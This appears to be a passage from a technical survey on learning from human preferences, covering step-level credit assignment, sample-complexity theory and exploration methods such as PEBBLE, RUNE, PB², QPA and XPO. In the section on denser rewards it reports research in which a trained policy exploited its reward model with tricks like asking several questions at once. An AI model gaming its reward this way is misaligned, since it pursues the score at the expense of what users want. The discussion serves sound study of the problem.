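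People could compare whole conversations instead, but *MUSIC* (2025) notes that this takes much longer than comparing single answers. Existing preference data are a poor substitute, because the two conversations in a pair often differ only in the last turn. Under DPO, the terms for the shared turns cancel, so such a pair contains no information about whether the earlier turns were good.

Liu and colleagues designed a method, iStar, that learns step rewards from preferences between complete runs. A step here is everything the agent writes before the environment responds, both its reasoning and its action. Each round of training has four parts:

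- The agent attempts the same task several times, and a program or a reward model separates the good runs from the bad ones.
- A second language model trains on pairs of good and bad runs with the DPO loss. The reference model in the formula is the agent's latest version, not the original model.
- The reward for a step is β times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the second model and the agent give to it. The program standardises these rewards over all the steps in the group to get a step advantage.
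- The agent trains on the sum of the run's ordinary advantage and a multiple of the step advantage. A bad step in a successful run can therefore have a negative total.

With models of 7 billion parameters and three random seeds, adding iStar to RLOO raised success on WebShop from 77.4% to 86.5%, and on a visual version of Sokoban from 86.3% to 91.7%. GiGPO, which compares different actions taken from the same state, reached 84.1% on WebShop, within the margin of error of iStar. A single-seed experiment tested the size of the unit:

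| Success rate (%) | WebShop | Visual Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Rewards for tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Rewards for steps | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The result in conversation was weaker. In SOTOPIA, two language models play out a social situation with private goals. Scores on the hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a scale from 0 to 10, or by about 2% and 7%. The first gain is within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as improvements of 14% and 48%.

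Wang and colleagues use a similar idea, implicit turn-wise policy optimisation (ITPO), but start from a score for the whole conversation instead of a preference. They fit a second language model so that its log-ratios, added up over the conversation, predict the score. The sum within each turn is that turn's reward. A normalised version converts the sums into shares of the actual score R:

reward for turn k = R · exp(S_k / η) / Σ exp(S_j / η)

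where S_k is the sum for turn k and η controls how evenly the credit spreads. If three turns have sums of 1, 0 and 0, η is 1 and the conversation scores 0.8, the turns receive 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17.

The table shows the results with RLOO. The scores combine success at the task with a penalty for length.

| Source of credit | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every turn | 21.8 | 35.3 | 61.2 |
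| Token rewards | 21.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| A language model as judge | 22.6 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| ITPO | 26.1 | 39.1 | 63.5 |
| ITPO, normalised | 29.3 | 39.6 | 66.1 |

Part of the gain in tutoring came from using fewer tokens. Plain ITPO solved the same share of problems as uniform credit (29.1%) but used 580 tokens instead of 1,440. The normalised version solved 32.5%. In the other two tasks, the quality of the documents and diagnoses improved.

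Three human experts also marked the best and worst turns in 32 of the tutoring and other conversations. The normalised rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. The judge in the training comparison was a much smaller model, chosen for its speed, so a stronger judge might have equalled or beaten ITPO but used more compute.

iStar and ITPO learned from scores supplied by programs and language models, not from human comparisons of conversations, and the users in ITPO were simulated. Other recent methods depend even more on signals that a human comparison doesn't provide. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply by how it changes a simulated user's emotional state, and *TreeHCA* (2026) branches a task into alternative continuations and passes their outcomes back to the earlier turns.

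### What a judgement at the end can teach

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an agent loses, in principle, when it sees only the total reward of an episode and not the reward of each step. They count the episodes that it needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. An episode has H steps and its total reward lies between 0 and 1. The main result rests on three assumptions:

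- *Realisability*: the functions that the learner can represent include the true reward function and the best policy's value function, at least approximately.
- *Bellman completeness*: if the learner takes any of its candidate reward and value functions and calculates values one step further back, it can represent the result as well.
- *Coverability*: one fixed distribution over states and actions covers the behaviour of all candidate policies. The coverability number C is the smallest factor such that, at each step, no policy visits any state and action more than C times as often as this distribution does.

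Their algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together. It prefers a pair that promises a high return, as long as the pair fits the totals seen so far. It then follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, for every h from 1 to H. Switching at different points helps to separate the effects of early and late actions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most about

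C · d · H³ / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the function classes. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the length takes eight times as many. The bound is only about H times larger than the one for GOLF, a comparable algorithm that sees the reward at every step.

The result extends to preferences when the agent compares each new trajectory with one from the reference policy and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons grows with C, H and ε in the same way, but the constant depends on how consistently people choose.

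Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely. An error in the reward model can keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the error, so even unlimited experience may not help. This is a worst case, but developers usually fit the reward model separately.

In text generation, the next state is the old text plus the new token. For tasks with such predictable transitions, Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that needs neither Bellman completeness nor a separate reward model. Its bound grows as H⁴, but C can be enormous for text. With two possible tokens at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 answers, and if the candidate policies include, for each answer, one that always writes it, C is 1,024. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so the bound is useful only if the candidate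 policies stay close to some common model.

There are also tasks where rewards for each step greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks with known transitions, whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. An agent that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even for ε = 0.1. They prove that learning from the sum is as hard as a known problem in which nearly every action gives the same result and only those near one unknown direction do better. The agent can infer that direction from the structure of the reward function when it sees the rewards separately, but not when it sees only their sum.

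### The case against denser rewards

If people supply denser rewards, they have to label every step, and if a program infers the rewards, they can be wrong in ways that the policy learns to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a reward model scored every reply in a simulated conversation and the policy was trained to maximise the average score. The policy learned much the same tricks as when it trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options. This shows that frequent scores don't prevent exploitation, but it doesn't show that they cause it, because the experiment didn't include a comparison with a single score at the end.

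Liu and colleagues achieved 89.1% success on WebShop when they calculated separate advantages for the step rewards and the final reward, but 81.3% when they added the step rewards directly to the final reward. They conclude that credit for a step should depend on whether the whole task succeeded. Chan and colleagues found no sign that ABC made exploitation of the reward model worse, but they warn that a method that is better at optimising the model's score could also be better at exploiting its errors.

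Dividing the score among tokens may help little when answers are short. Chan and colleagues' model trained stably on film reviews of 20 to 30 tokens with a single final score, although ABC still learned faster. Factors other than length also matter, since their summaries were usually longer than the reviews but showed no measurable gain. A developer can easily test where any benefit comes from by first splitting the score evenly among the tokens. If that works as well as a more elaborate method, the benefit comes from rewarding tokens sooner, not from knowing which ones mattered.

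## Finding behaviour worth comparing and choosing the pairs

Before a person can judge anything, the agent has to do something worth judging, and the program has to select it from the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### Two unknowns

The agent can learn how the world responds to its actions (the *dynamics*) on its own, but learning what a person prefers takes that person's time. Wirth and colleagues point out that a trajectory contains information about the dynamics even if nobody judges it, so the agent can generate many more trajectories than the person judges.

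Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door through a corridor or a courtyard. The person giving feedback would much rather it used the courtyard, because people work in the corridor. The untrained policy chooses the corridor 95% of the time. If the person compares ten pairs of runs, the chance that all 20 runs use the corridor is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If that happens, the person compares only corridor runs and prefers the faster ones, so the reward model learns to score fast corridor runs highly. It has no data on the courtyard, so its scores there depend on how the network happens to generalise. If those scores are lower than the corridor's, training makes the robot choose the courtyard even less often. Once it chooses the courtyard only 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of the next 20 runs will include it.

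The finished reward model agrees with every answer the person gave, and the policy is nearly optimal for it. But the policy is still the wrong one, and comparing more corridor runs would only make the robot faster in the corridor.

If the robot has never driven through the courtyard, it needs to explore the dynamics. If it drove there often during training but the program never showed anyone a clip of it, the program needs to explore preferences.

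### Random variation or deliberate exploration

New trajectories should differ from those the person has already judged. They should also be reasonably good. If the task is walking, for example, comparing two trajectories that both end in a fall gives little information about the best way to walk.

Most of the algorithms that Wirth and colleagues reviewed, including that of Christiano and colleagues, have the policy pick its actions with some randomness, so it sometimes departs from the action currently estimated to be best. They rely on these departures to explore the person's preferences well enough too, which doesn't happen in the corridor example.

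Other algorithms explore deliberately, by calculating which behaviour would reduce the uncertainty most. This usually works better when the policy has few parameters, but it doesn't scale well to larger policies. Some of these algorithms, such as those by Riad Akrour and colleagues, treat the two unknowns separately. A random search over policies explores the dynamics, and an extra term in the objective favours behaviour that would reveal more about the person's preferences. As a result, the agent has to run many new trajectories before each question.

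People can also steer the exploration themselves. In a 2010 system by Matt Zucker and colleagues, the expert could choose any state the planner had visited and give a preference about it. Ashesh Jain and colleagues let the user correct a trajectory and treated the correction as a preference for the new version over the old one. A single correction that sent the delivery robot through the courtyard would add the better route to the data.

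The program also needs a rule for how often to request comparisons. Some algorithms request one for every pair, which takes 45 comparisons for ten trajectories. Comparing each new trajectory only with the best one so far takes nine, but the trajectories must be directly comparable, usually because they start in the same state. Optimising the policy fully before each request saves comparisons but can waste many trajectories on an objective that is still badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by requesting new comparisons after every policy update.

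### Putting a value on a question

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed two criteria for choosing a question, which Wirth and colleagues set out. Both start from a probability distribution over policies, given the answers so far. The program draws two policies π₁ and π₂ from it and calculates how different their trajectories are on average:

D(π₁, π₂) = average of d(τ₁, τ₂), with τ₁ from π₁ and τ₂ from π₂

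where d measures the difference between two trajectories. If D exceeds a threshold, the program asks the person to compare a trajectory from each. The idea is that if two plausible policies behave very differently, it is useful to rule one of them out. A corridor policy and a courtyard policy would pass this test, but so would two policies that differ in some way the person doesn't care about.

The other criterion is the expected change in belief. For each candidate pair, the program calculates

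V( P(π | answers so far) ‖ P(π | answers so far and the new one) )

where V is a measure of the distance between two distributions. It then asks the question with the largest expected change. This takes more calculation, because the program has to work out its new beliefs for every candidate.

Akrour and colleagues started in 2011 with a simpler rule, which adds a diversity term to a policy's estimated utility:

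U(π) + α · min Δ(π, π′)

The minimum is over all earlier policies π′. With S₁ for the number of states that only π visits, S₂ for those that only π′ visits, and S₃ for those that both visit,

Δ(π, π′) = (S₁ + S₂ − S₃) / ( √(S₁ + S₃) · √(S₂ + S₃) )

If two policies each visit ten states, Δ is −1 when all ten are the same, 0.8 when they share four and 2 when they share none. The courtyard would get a large bonus for being new, regardless of how likely the person is to like it.

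Their next criterion takes that chance into account. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, aim to find a good policy with few questions and treat an accurate utility function only as a means to it. Write τ\* for the best trajectory so far and τ for a new candidate. The *expected utility of selection* is

P(τ ≻ τ\*) · E[ U(τ) | τ ≻ τ\* ] + P(τ\* ≻ τ) · E[ U(τ\*) | τ\* ≻ τ ]

This is the expected utility of whichever trajectory the agent would keep after getting the answer. Suppose the best corridor run is worth 5. A slightly different corridor run is equally likely to be worth 4.5 or 5.5, and a courtyard run is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8.

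| | Average utility | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different corridor run | 5.0 | 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.25 |
| Courtyard run | 4.0 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 |

An agent that maximised average utility would try the corridor again. An agent using the criterion tries the courtyard, because a bad result there uses up only one question and a good result is a large improvement. A rule based only on how uncertain the answer is would rate the two candidates equally, since each has a 50% chance of beating the current best.

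The exact criterion takes too much computation for a robot's policy, so Akrour and colleagues used an approximation. They report that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy in Mountain Car and in a simulated cancer treatment task. Both tasks are small compared with those later researchers tackled with neural networks.

*OPRIDE* (2026) applies the same idea to offline learning, where the agent can explore only by choosing which parts of its dataset to ask about. It argues that choosing questions for what they reveal about the reward function can waste effort on states the best policy would never visit. Its algorithm instead chooses questions for what they reveal about the best policy, using differences in the predicted values of the trajectories.

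### PEBBLE: exploring before the first question

These calculations are infeasible with neural networks, so researchers use simpler bonuses and approximations. Much of the later work builds on the method in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which addresses a problem at the start of training. A random policy visits few states and moves incoherently, so the first clips contain little information and people find them hard to judge.

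PEBBLE therefore gives the agent a period of *unsupervised pre-training*, before anyone compares anything. The agent's reward in this period is for reaching unfamiliar states:

reward = log( distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far )

The reward is 0 if that distance is 1, and −2.3 if it is 0.1. Maximising this reward spreads the agent's experience over as many states as possible. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.

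PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used learn only from fresh experience, and they need a lot of it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. The reward model scores each step when it is stored, but these scores soon go out of date, so PEBBLE rescores all the stored steps whenever the reward model changes.

Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE did better than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Its results still depend heavily on the number of comparisons. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports later tests in which PEBBLE taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The average return was 205 after 60 comparisons, 389 after 100 and 571 after 150, compared with 949 for an agent given the true reward.

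Pre-training explores only the dynamics, because the bonus doesn't depend on what people want. It would probably send the delivery robot through the courtyard. But a robot with many joints has far more possible states than it can visit, and most of them don't interest anyone.

### RUNE: a bonus for uncertain rewards

The method of Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, aims the exploration at preferences. It is called RUNE and works on top of PEBBLE or another preference-based algorithm. The program fits three reward models to the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and different batches of data. The agent's reward for each step is then

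mean of the three scores + β · standard deviation of the three scores

The standard deviation is large where the three models disagree, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that people have given little feedback about such behaviour. The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent gradually shifts from exploring to collecting the predicted reward.

Suppose the three models give a step in the corridor 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a step in the courtyard −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.3, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.49, so the courtyard earns 0.02 more per step. Since the scores lie between −1 and 1, the bonus cannot exceed about 0.06 per step, and it matters only when two behaviours have similar mean scores.

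The main tests used robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true return. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE (%) | PEBBLE with RUNE (%) | PEBBLE with twice the comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 500 | 86 | 99 | 94 |
| Close a door | 500 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
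| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64 | 80 | 66 |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

On every task, RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE did with twice as many comparisons. But five runs are too few to be confident in the individual results. On closing a door, PEBBLE's 80% success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so RUNE's whole gain on that task may come from one failed PEBBLE run.

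Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses for exploring the dynamics: one for unfamiliar states, one for disagreement among models that predict the next state, and one for errors in such predictions. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. This suggests that exploring the dynamics is useful, but that directing exploration towards uncertain preferences is more useful.

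RUNE depends on the reward models disagreeing where they have little preference data. But networks with the same design and training data often generalise in the same way. If all three gave the courtyard a similarly low score, the bonus there would be close to zero even though nobody had judged it.

### PB²: several agents instead of one

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that this happens in practice. They trained three agents together, each on its own reward network from an ensemble, as a rough neural version of Dueling Posterior Sampling. The reward networks soon looked very similar, the agents' trajectories overlapped heavily, and the results were about the same as with one agent and one reward model.

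Their own method, PB², also trains three agents, but it uses one reward model and rewards the agents directly for being different. One agent is the *anchor*, which only maximises the learned reward. A separate network, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and guesses which agent was there. The other two agents receive

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct agent i. If the discriminator can't tell the three agents apart, q is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. If it is 90% sure of the right agent, the logarithm is −0.11. Each agent therefore gains by going where the others don't.

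An agent receives this bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, and otherwise trains on the learned reward alone. This condition prevents it from doing things that are merely odd. After each round of comparisons, the program copies the anchor's networks to the other two agents and switches the bonus off for about 5,000 steps, so that all three can adapt to the new reward model before they separate again. People compare pairs drawn from different agents.

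One test was a maze in which a point had to reach a goal. Driss and colleagues compared PB² with QPA, a method by Hu and colleagues that trains one agent and collects comparisons only of its latest behaviour. After the same four comparisons, both methods favoured the upper left of the maze, which is a dead end. QPA still favoured it after 20 comparisons. With PB², one of the three agents had found a better path by the twelfth comparison. Comparing that path with those of the other two agents corrected the reward model, and all three were following the better path by the sixteenth comparison.

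The table shows the average return over five runs in this maze and in a square with no walls. TS is the version with an ensemble of reward networks and no diversity bonus.

| Task and number of comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 | −321 |
| Open square, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 | −116 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
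| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 | 107 |

PB² was clearly ahead with four comparisons in the open square and with 20 in the maze. It was not ahead with ten in the square or eight in the maze, but the differences there are well within the variation between runs. RUNE did worse than PEBBLE in six of the eight combinations of task and budget tested, which fits the suspicion that disagreement among reward models isn't a useful guide after only a few comparisons.

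On simulated walking and running tasks, PB² and QPA did about equally well with a perfect judge. Driss and colleagues then made the judge answer at random whenever the returns of two clips were within 10% of each other. With this judge, PB² reached a return of about 750 on one walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and about 350 for PEBBLE. PB²'s advantage here seems to come from comparing clips from different agents, which are easier to tell apart.

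PB² can also miss useful behaviour, because it rewards agents for being different only where the current reward model already predicts nearly as much reward as the anchor gets. If the reward model scores the courtyard at half the corridor's value, an agent that goes to the courtyard loses its bonus, and the learned reward draws it back to the corridor. The method also has to train three policies, and it was tested without human participants.

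*UBP2* (2026) treats exploration as a planning problem in which the agent has to produce informative behaviour with a limited number of comparisons.

### Which pair to ask about

Once the program has a store of clips, it has to choose pairs for comparison. Christiano and colleagues ranked pairs by how much their reward models' predictions differed. Lee and colleagues tested that method against choosing pairs at random and against choosing the pairs whose predicted answer was most uncertain.

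An uncertain answer isn't always an informative one. Suppose three reward models, all equally plausible so far, predict the probability that the person prefers the first clip in each of two pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical corridor runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corridor run against courtyard run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average prediction is 0.5 both times. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is its *entropy* in bits:

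H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(0.5) is 1 bit, the maximum. Choosing by the entropy of the average prediction would therefore rate the two pairs equally.

What a label is worth depends on how much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing which reward model is right. The rest is randomness in the person's answer, which would remain even if the program had the right model. The expected *information gain* subtracts the second from the total:

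information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

For the two corridor runs, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because all three models give each answer a 50% chance and so neither answer favours one model over another. For the corridor against the courtyard, H(0.9) and H(0.1) are both 0.47, so the average entropy is (0.47 + 0.47 + 1) / 3 = 0.65 and the gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. If the person chooses the corridor, the models' probabilities change from one third each to 60%, 7% and 33%.

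Choosing the pair with the most disagreement between the reward models also gives the right pair here. The standard deviation of the three predictions is 0 for the two corridor runs and 0.33 for the corridor against the courtyard. Disagreement can replace information gain and takes less computation, but both measures are only as good as the set of reward models used to compute them. If the three models had agreed about the courtyard by accident, both measures would have been close to zero.

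*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a continuous range of reward models. The method first trains one network on an initial batch of comparisons, records the weights as they change, and finds a few directions in which they varied most. It then keeps a probability distribution over positions along those directions, uses it to choose each question, and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity. This takes far less computation than tracking the uncertainty of every weight, but it leaves out uncertainty in other directions.

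### When informative questions don't help

Rules for choosing which pairs to compare have often improved little on random choice. Christiano and colleagues found that their disagreement rule did worse than random choice on some tasks. Hu and colleagues note that later work, including the tests of PEBBLE, found only small gains over choosing at random.

Their explanation is *query–policy misalignment*, which means that the pairs chosen for comparison show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. PEBBLE chooses pairs from a large store of past experience. A clip of the robot flailing on the ground may contain a lot of information about the reward function, but it doesn't help a robot that can already stand and is learning to walk.

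Hu and colleagues first showed this on a small task in which an agent crosses an open square to a goal. They gave PEBBLE eight comparisons and tried three ways of choosing the pairs. Random choice and disagreement both tended to select clips from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. Choosing from the most recent clips avoided this and led to much better performance.

QPA, which stands for query–policy alignment, applies the idea to larger tasks with three changes to PEBBLE:

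- It draws the pairs at random from the latest few trajectories, usually ten.
- Half of the experience that the policy trains on also comes from these trajectories, so the agent learns most about the states where the reward model has just improved.
- It cuts 20 pairs of slightly shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, which chose pairs by disagreement. A program with access to the true reward judged the pairs, and each result is an average over five runs.

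| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah robot running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 84 | 100 |

QPA had the higher average in all 15 tabulated combinations of task and budget. The gains were large in walking and running but small for the robot arm, where the results also varied widely between runs.

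Because QPA changes three things at once, these results don't show how much the choice of pairs contributed. Hu and colleagues therefore tested PEBBLE with only the choice of pairs changed, and performance improved considerably on the three walking and running tasks they tried. They also measured the misalignment directly by calculating how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each clip chosen for comparison. This likelihood was low for the clips PEBBLE normally chooses and much higher for recent clips. In a small test with 100 comparisons made by the researchers themselves, QPA also learned to run better than PEBBLE did.

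They give a short theoretical argument too. If the reward model's average error is ε on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and the error in the estimated values that comes from other sources is α, then the total error in those values is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error. The reward model can be completely wrong elsewhere without affecting this bound.

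However, the bound covers only the behaviour the agent already has. A reward model that is perfect in the corridor satisfies it with ε = 0, but the robot still never discovers the courtyard. Hu and colleagues recognise that exploration matters, but they want it to come from the policy. SAC rewards the agent for varying its actions, and QPA did worse without this reward. It also did worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole store of past experience. Old clips add little exploration because they show only what the agent has already done and mostly stopped doing.

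Random variation in the policy isn't always enough. In the maze, QPA stayed in the dead end even with SAC's varied actions. The difference between the two sets of results may come from the tasks. A robot learning to walk can improve through many small changes to what it already does, so questions about its latest behaviour are the most useful. In a maze, or with a corridor and a courtyard, small changes to the current behaviour don't lead to the better one. PB² combines the two approaches by asking about recent behaviour from several different agents.

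Almost all of this evidence comes from judgements made by programs, which can differ from people's in ways that matter for choosing pairs. In the running task, the program ranked a cheetah that slid along lying down above one that stood still, because it scored only speed. According to Hu and colleagues, people would usually prefer the standing one. The agents that learned from people also ran more naturally.

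### Recognising too little exploration

Too little exploration is hard to see from the usual training curves because successful training looks the same. In both cases, the reward model predicts the person's answers well, the learned return rises and levels off, and the behaviour stops changing. But when the agent has explored too little, people who watch it can think of something better, and further comparisons don't bring the agent any closer to it.

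Some quantities are cheap to record at every round of questions and give earlier warning:

| What to log | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the chosen clips under the current policy | much lower than for fresh clips | the pairs come from outdated behaviour |
| Difference between the two clips in a pair, and the share of ties and skipped pairs | clips grow more alike, and ties and skips increase | the policy has narrowed |
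| Distance from new states to the nearest ones already visited | falls towards zero early in training | the agent has stopped exploring the dynamics |
| Disagreement among reward models on fresh behaviour | almost zero after a few comparisons | the models are too similar to show uncertainty |

A robot can get a high likelihood in the first row without exploring well. It would score perfectly if it only ever used the corridor and was asked only about the corridor. The likelihood is useful together with a measure of how varied the robot's behaviour is.

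The developer can't use these numbers to find a good behaviour that the agent has never produced. Examples have to come from somewhere else, such as a demonstration, an agent trained from a different random seed, or clips from unsupervised pre-training. People can compare a few of these with the current policy's best attempts. If they regularly prefer the outside behaviour, the agent has settled on its current behaviour too early.

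The stored data can then help locate the fault. If the preferred behaviour appears nowhere in the agent's experience, the agent didn't explore the dynamics enough, and a novelty bonus or a second agent may help. If the behaviour is in the stored data but no pair included it, the fault lies in the choice of pairs. If people saw it and preferred it but the reward model still gives it a low score, the fault lies in fitting the reward model. If the agent misses the courtyard even when it trains on the true reward in a simulator, it has a problem exploring the dynamics, and choosing different pairs won't solve it.

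## Exploration when the learner is a language model

A delivery robot may have to find its way to the courtyard before anyone can judge how it drives there. A language model, by contrast, has no unknown dynamics to explore, because writing a token just adds it to the end of the text. The model also gives every answer some probability, unless the developer restricts sampling to the few most likely tokens. But a good answer can be so unlikely that the model never produces it while people are giving feedback.

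Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the program samples eight answers in each round. The chance that the eight include the best answer is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or 0.08%. After 1,000 rounds on the same prompt, there is still a 45% chance that it has never appeared. If the program picks two of the eight at random for a person to compare, the chance that the pair includes the best answer is only 0.02%, the same as if the program had sampled only two answers. A better rule for choosing the pair can raise this to at most 0.08%, because it can choose only from the eight samples.

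### Fixed or fresh comparisons

In *offline* training, the developer trains on a fixed set of human comparisons between answers from the starting model. In *online* training, people keep comparing new answers from the current policy.

Fresh comparisons help most when training can reach a good answer in steps. Suppose the best answer combines two unusual choices, each with an independent probability of 1 in 100, and either choice alone makes an answer visibly better. In a fixed set of comparisons, each choice appears in about 1 in 100 answers but the combination in only 1 in 10,000, so the reward model must extrapolate to score the two together. With fresh comparisons, training first makes each choice more common. Once each has a probability of one half, a quarter of answers contain both, and people can judge the combination directly. But if each choice is useless without the other, like two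 steps of a proof, early comparisons won't favor either one alone, so training won't make them more common.

*Coverage* here means how well the starting model's answers include those of a good policy. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the *coverage coefficient*

C = maximum over prompts and answers of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

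where π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty for drift. Roughly, C is the number of answers one has to sample from the starting model before a very good one turns up.

Coverage determines how far a developer can rely on a fixed set of comparisons. If no answer is more than C times as likely under a policy as under the starting model, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most C times its average error on the starting model's. An average error of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.03 when C is 3, but when C is 7,000 the bound is 70, which is too large to be useful. Fresh comparisons avoid this problem because they correct the reward model on the answers the current policy produces.

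C also depends on β, the strength of the penalty, because π\*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the 1-in-10,000 answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0.

| β | Probability of the rare answer under π\* | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 146 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 10,000 |

Failing to find the rare answer matters little when the penalty is strong, because even the best policy hardly ever gives it, but the best policy depends on that answer when the penalty is weak.

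In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and fresh data on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The offline version used only the starting model's answers. The periodic version otherwise worked the same way, but after every 25,600 comparisons it retrained both networks on all the data and switched to the new policy's answers. The online version updated both networks after every 64 comparisons. With the same number of comparisons, the periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one.

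The periodic version gives cleaner evidence for the value of fresh data, because the online version also trained the policy differently. The online version learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers as well as from random pairs, and it used an *affirmative nudge*, a small positive constant added to each answer's training signal. The basic signal is the answer's predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues added the constant because online performance collapsed after a number of batches without it. With a constant of 0.05, for example, a pair with a predicted preference of 73% would give signals of +0.28 and −0.18 instead of +0.23 and −0.23.

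### Optimism as an extra term in the loss

Even with fresh comparisons, ordinary sampling finds rare answers only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this *passive exploration* and prove that it can make online DPO fail. In their example, a task has only two possible answers, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. There is a fixed chance that every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1 / (8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. The number of rounds is about 260 with β = 0.02 and about 134,000 with β = 0.01.

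Online DPO samples both answers in a pair from the current policy. When both are the common answer, their terms in the DPO formula cancel, and the comparison provides no information.

The algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), makes two changes. It takes one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the starting model, and it adds a term to the loss that training minimises:

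XPO loss = DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ | x)

The sum runs over all the starting model's answers ỹ collected so far, and α sets the strength of the term. Giving these answers less probability lowers the loss. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the policy must then give more probability to other answers. The DPO loss counteracts this shift if the comparisons show that the starting model's answers are better.

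Suppose the first 100 rounds of the two-answer task produce only the common answer. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the extra term moves the policy towards the rare answer, as far as the limits on the policy allow. The next pair is likely to contain one answer of each kind. If the person prefers the rare answer, the DPO loss also moves the policy towards it. If not, a few more such comparisons move the policy back towards the common one.

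This is a form of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. Chen and colleagues use the same principle when they favour reward and value functions that promise a high return. To see how the extra term does this, write V\*(x) for the best achievable value on a prompt, including the penalty for drift. For every answer y, the best policy satisfies

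V\*(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Putting another policy into the right-hand side gives an estimate of the value that policy implies. The estimate rises when the policy makes one of the starting model's answers less likely. With β = 0.1, halving the answer's probability adds 0.07. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours one that implies a high value.

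Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best policy after a number of comparisons that grows roughly as

K · log|Π| / ε²

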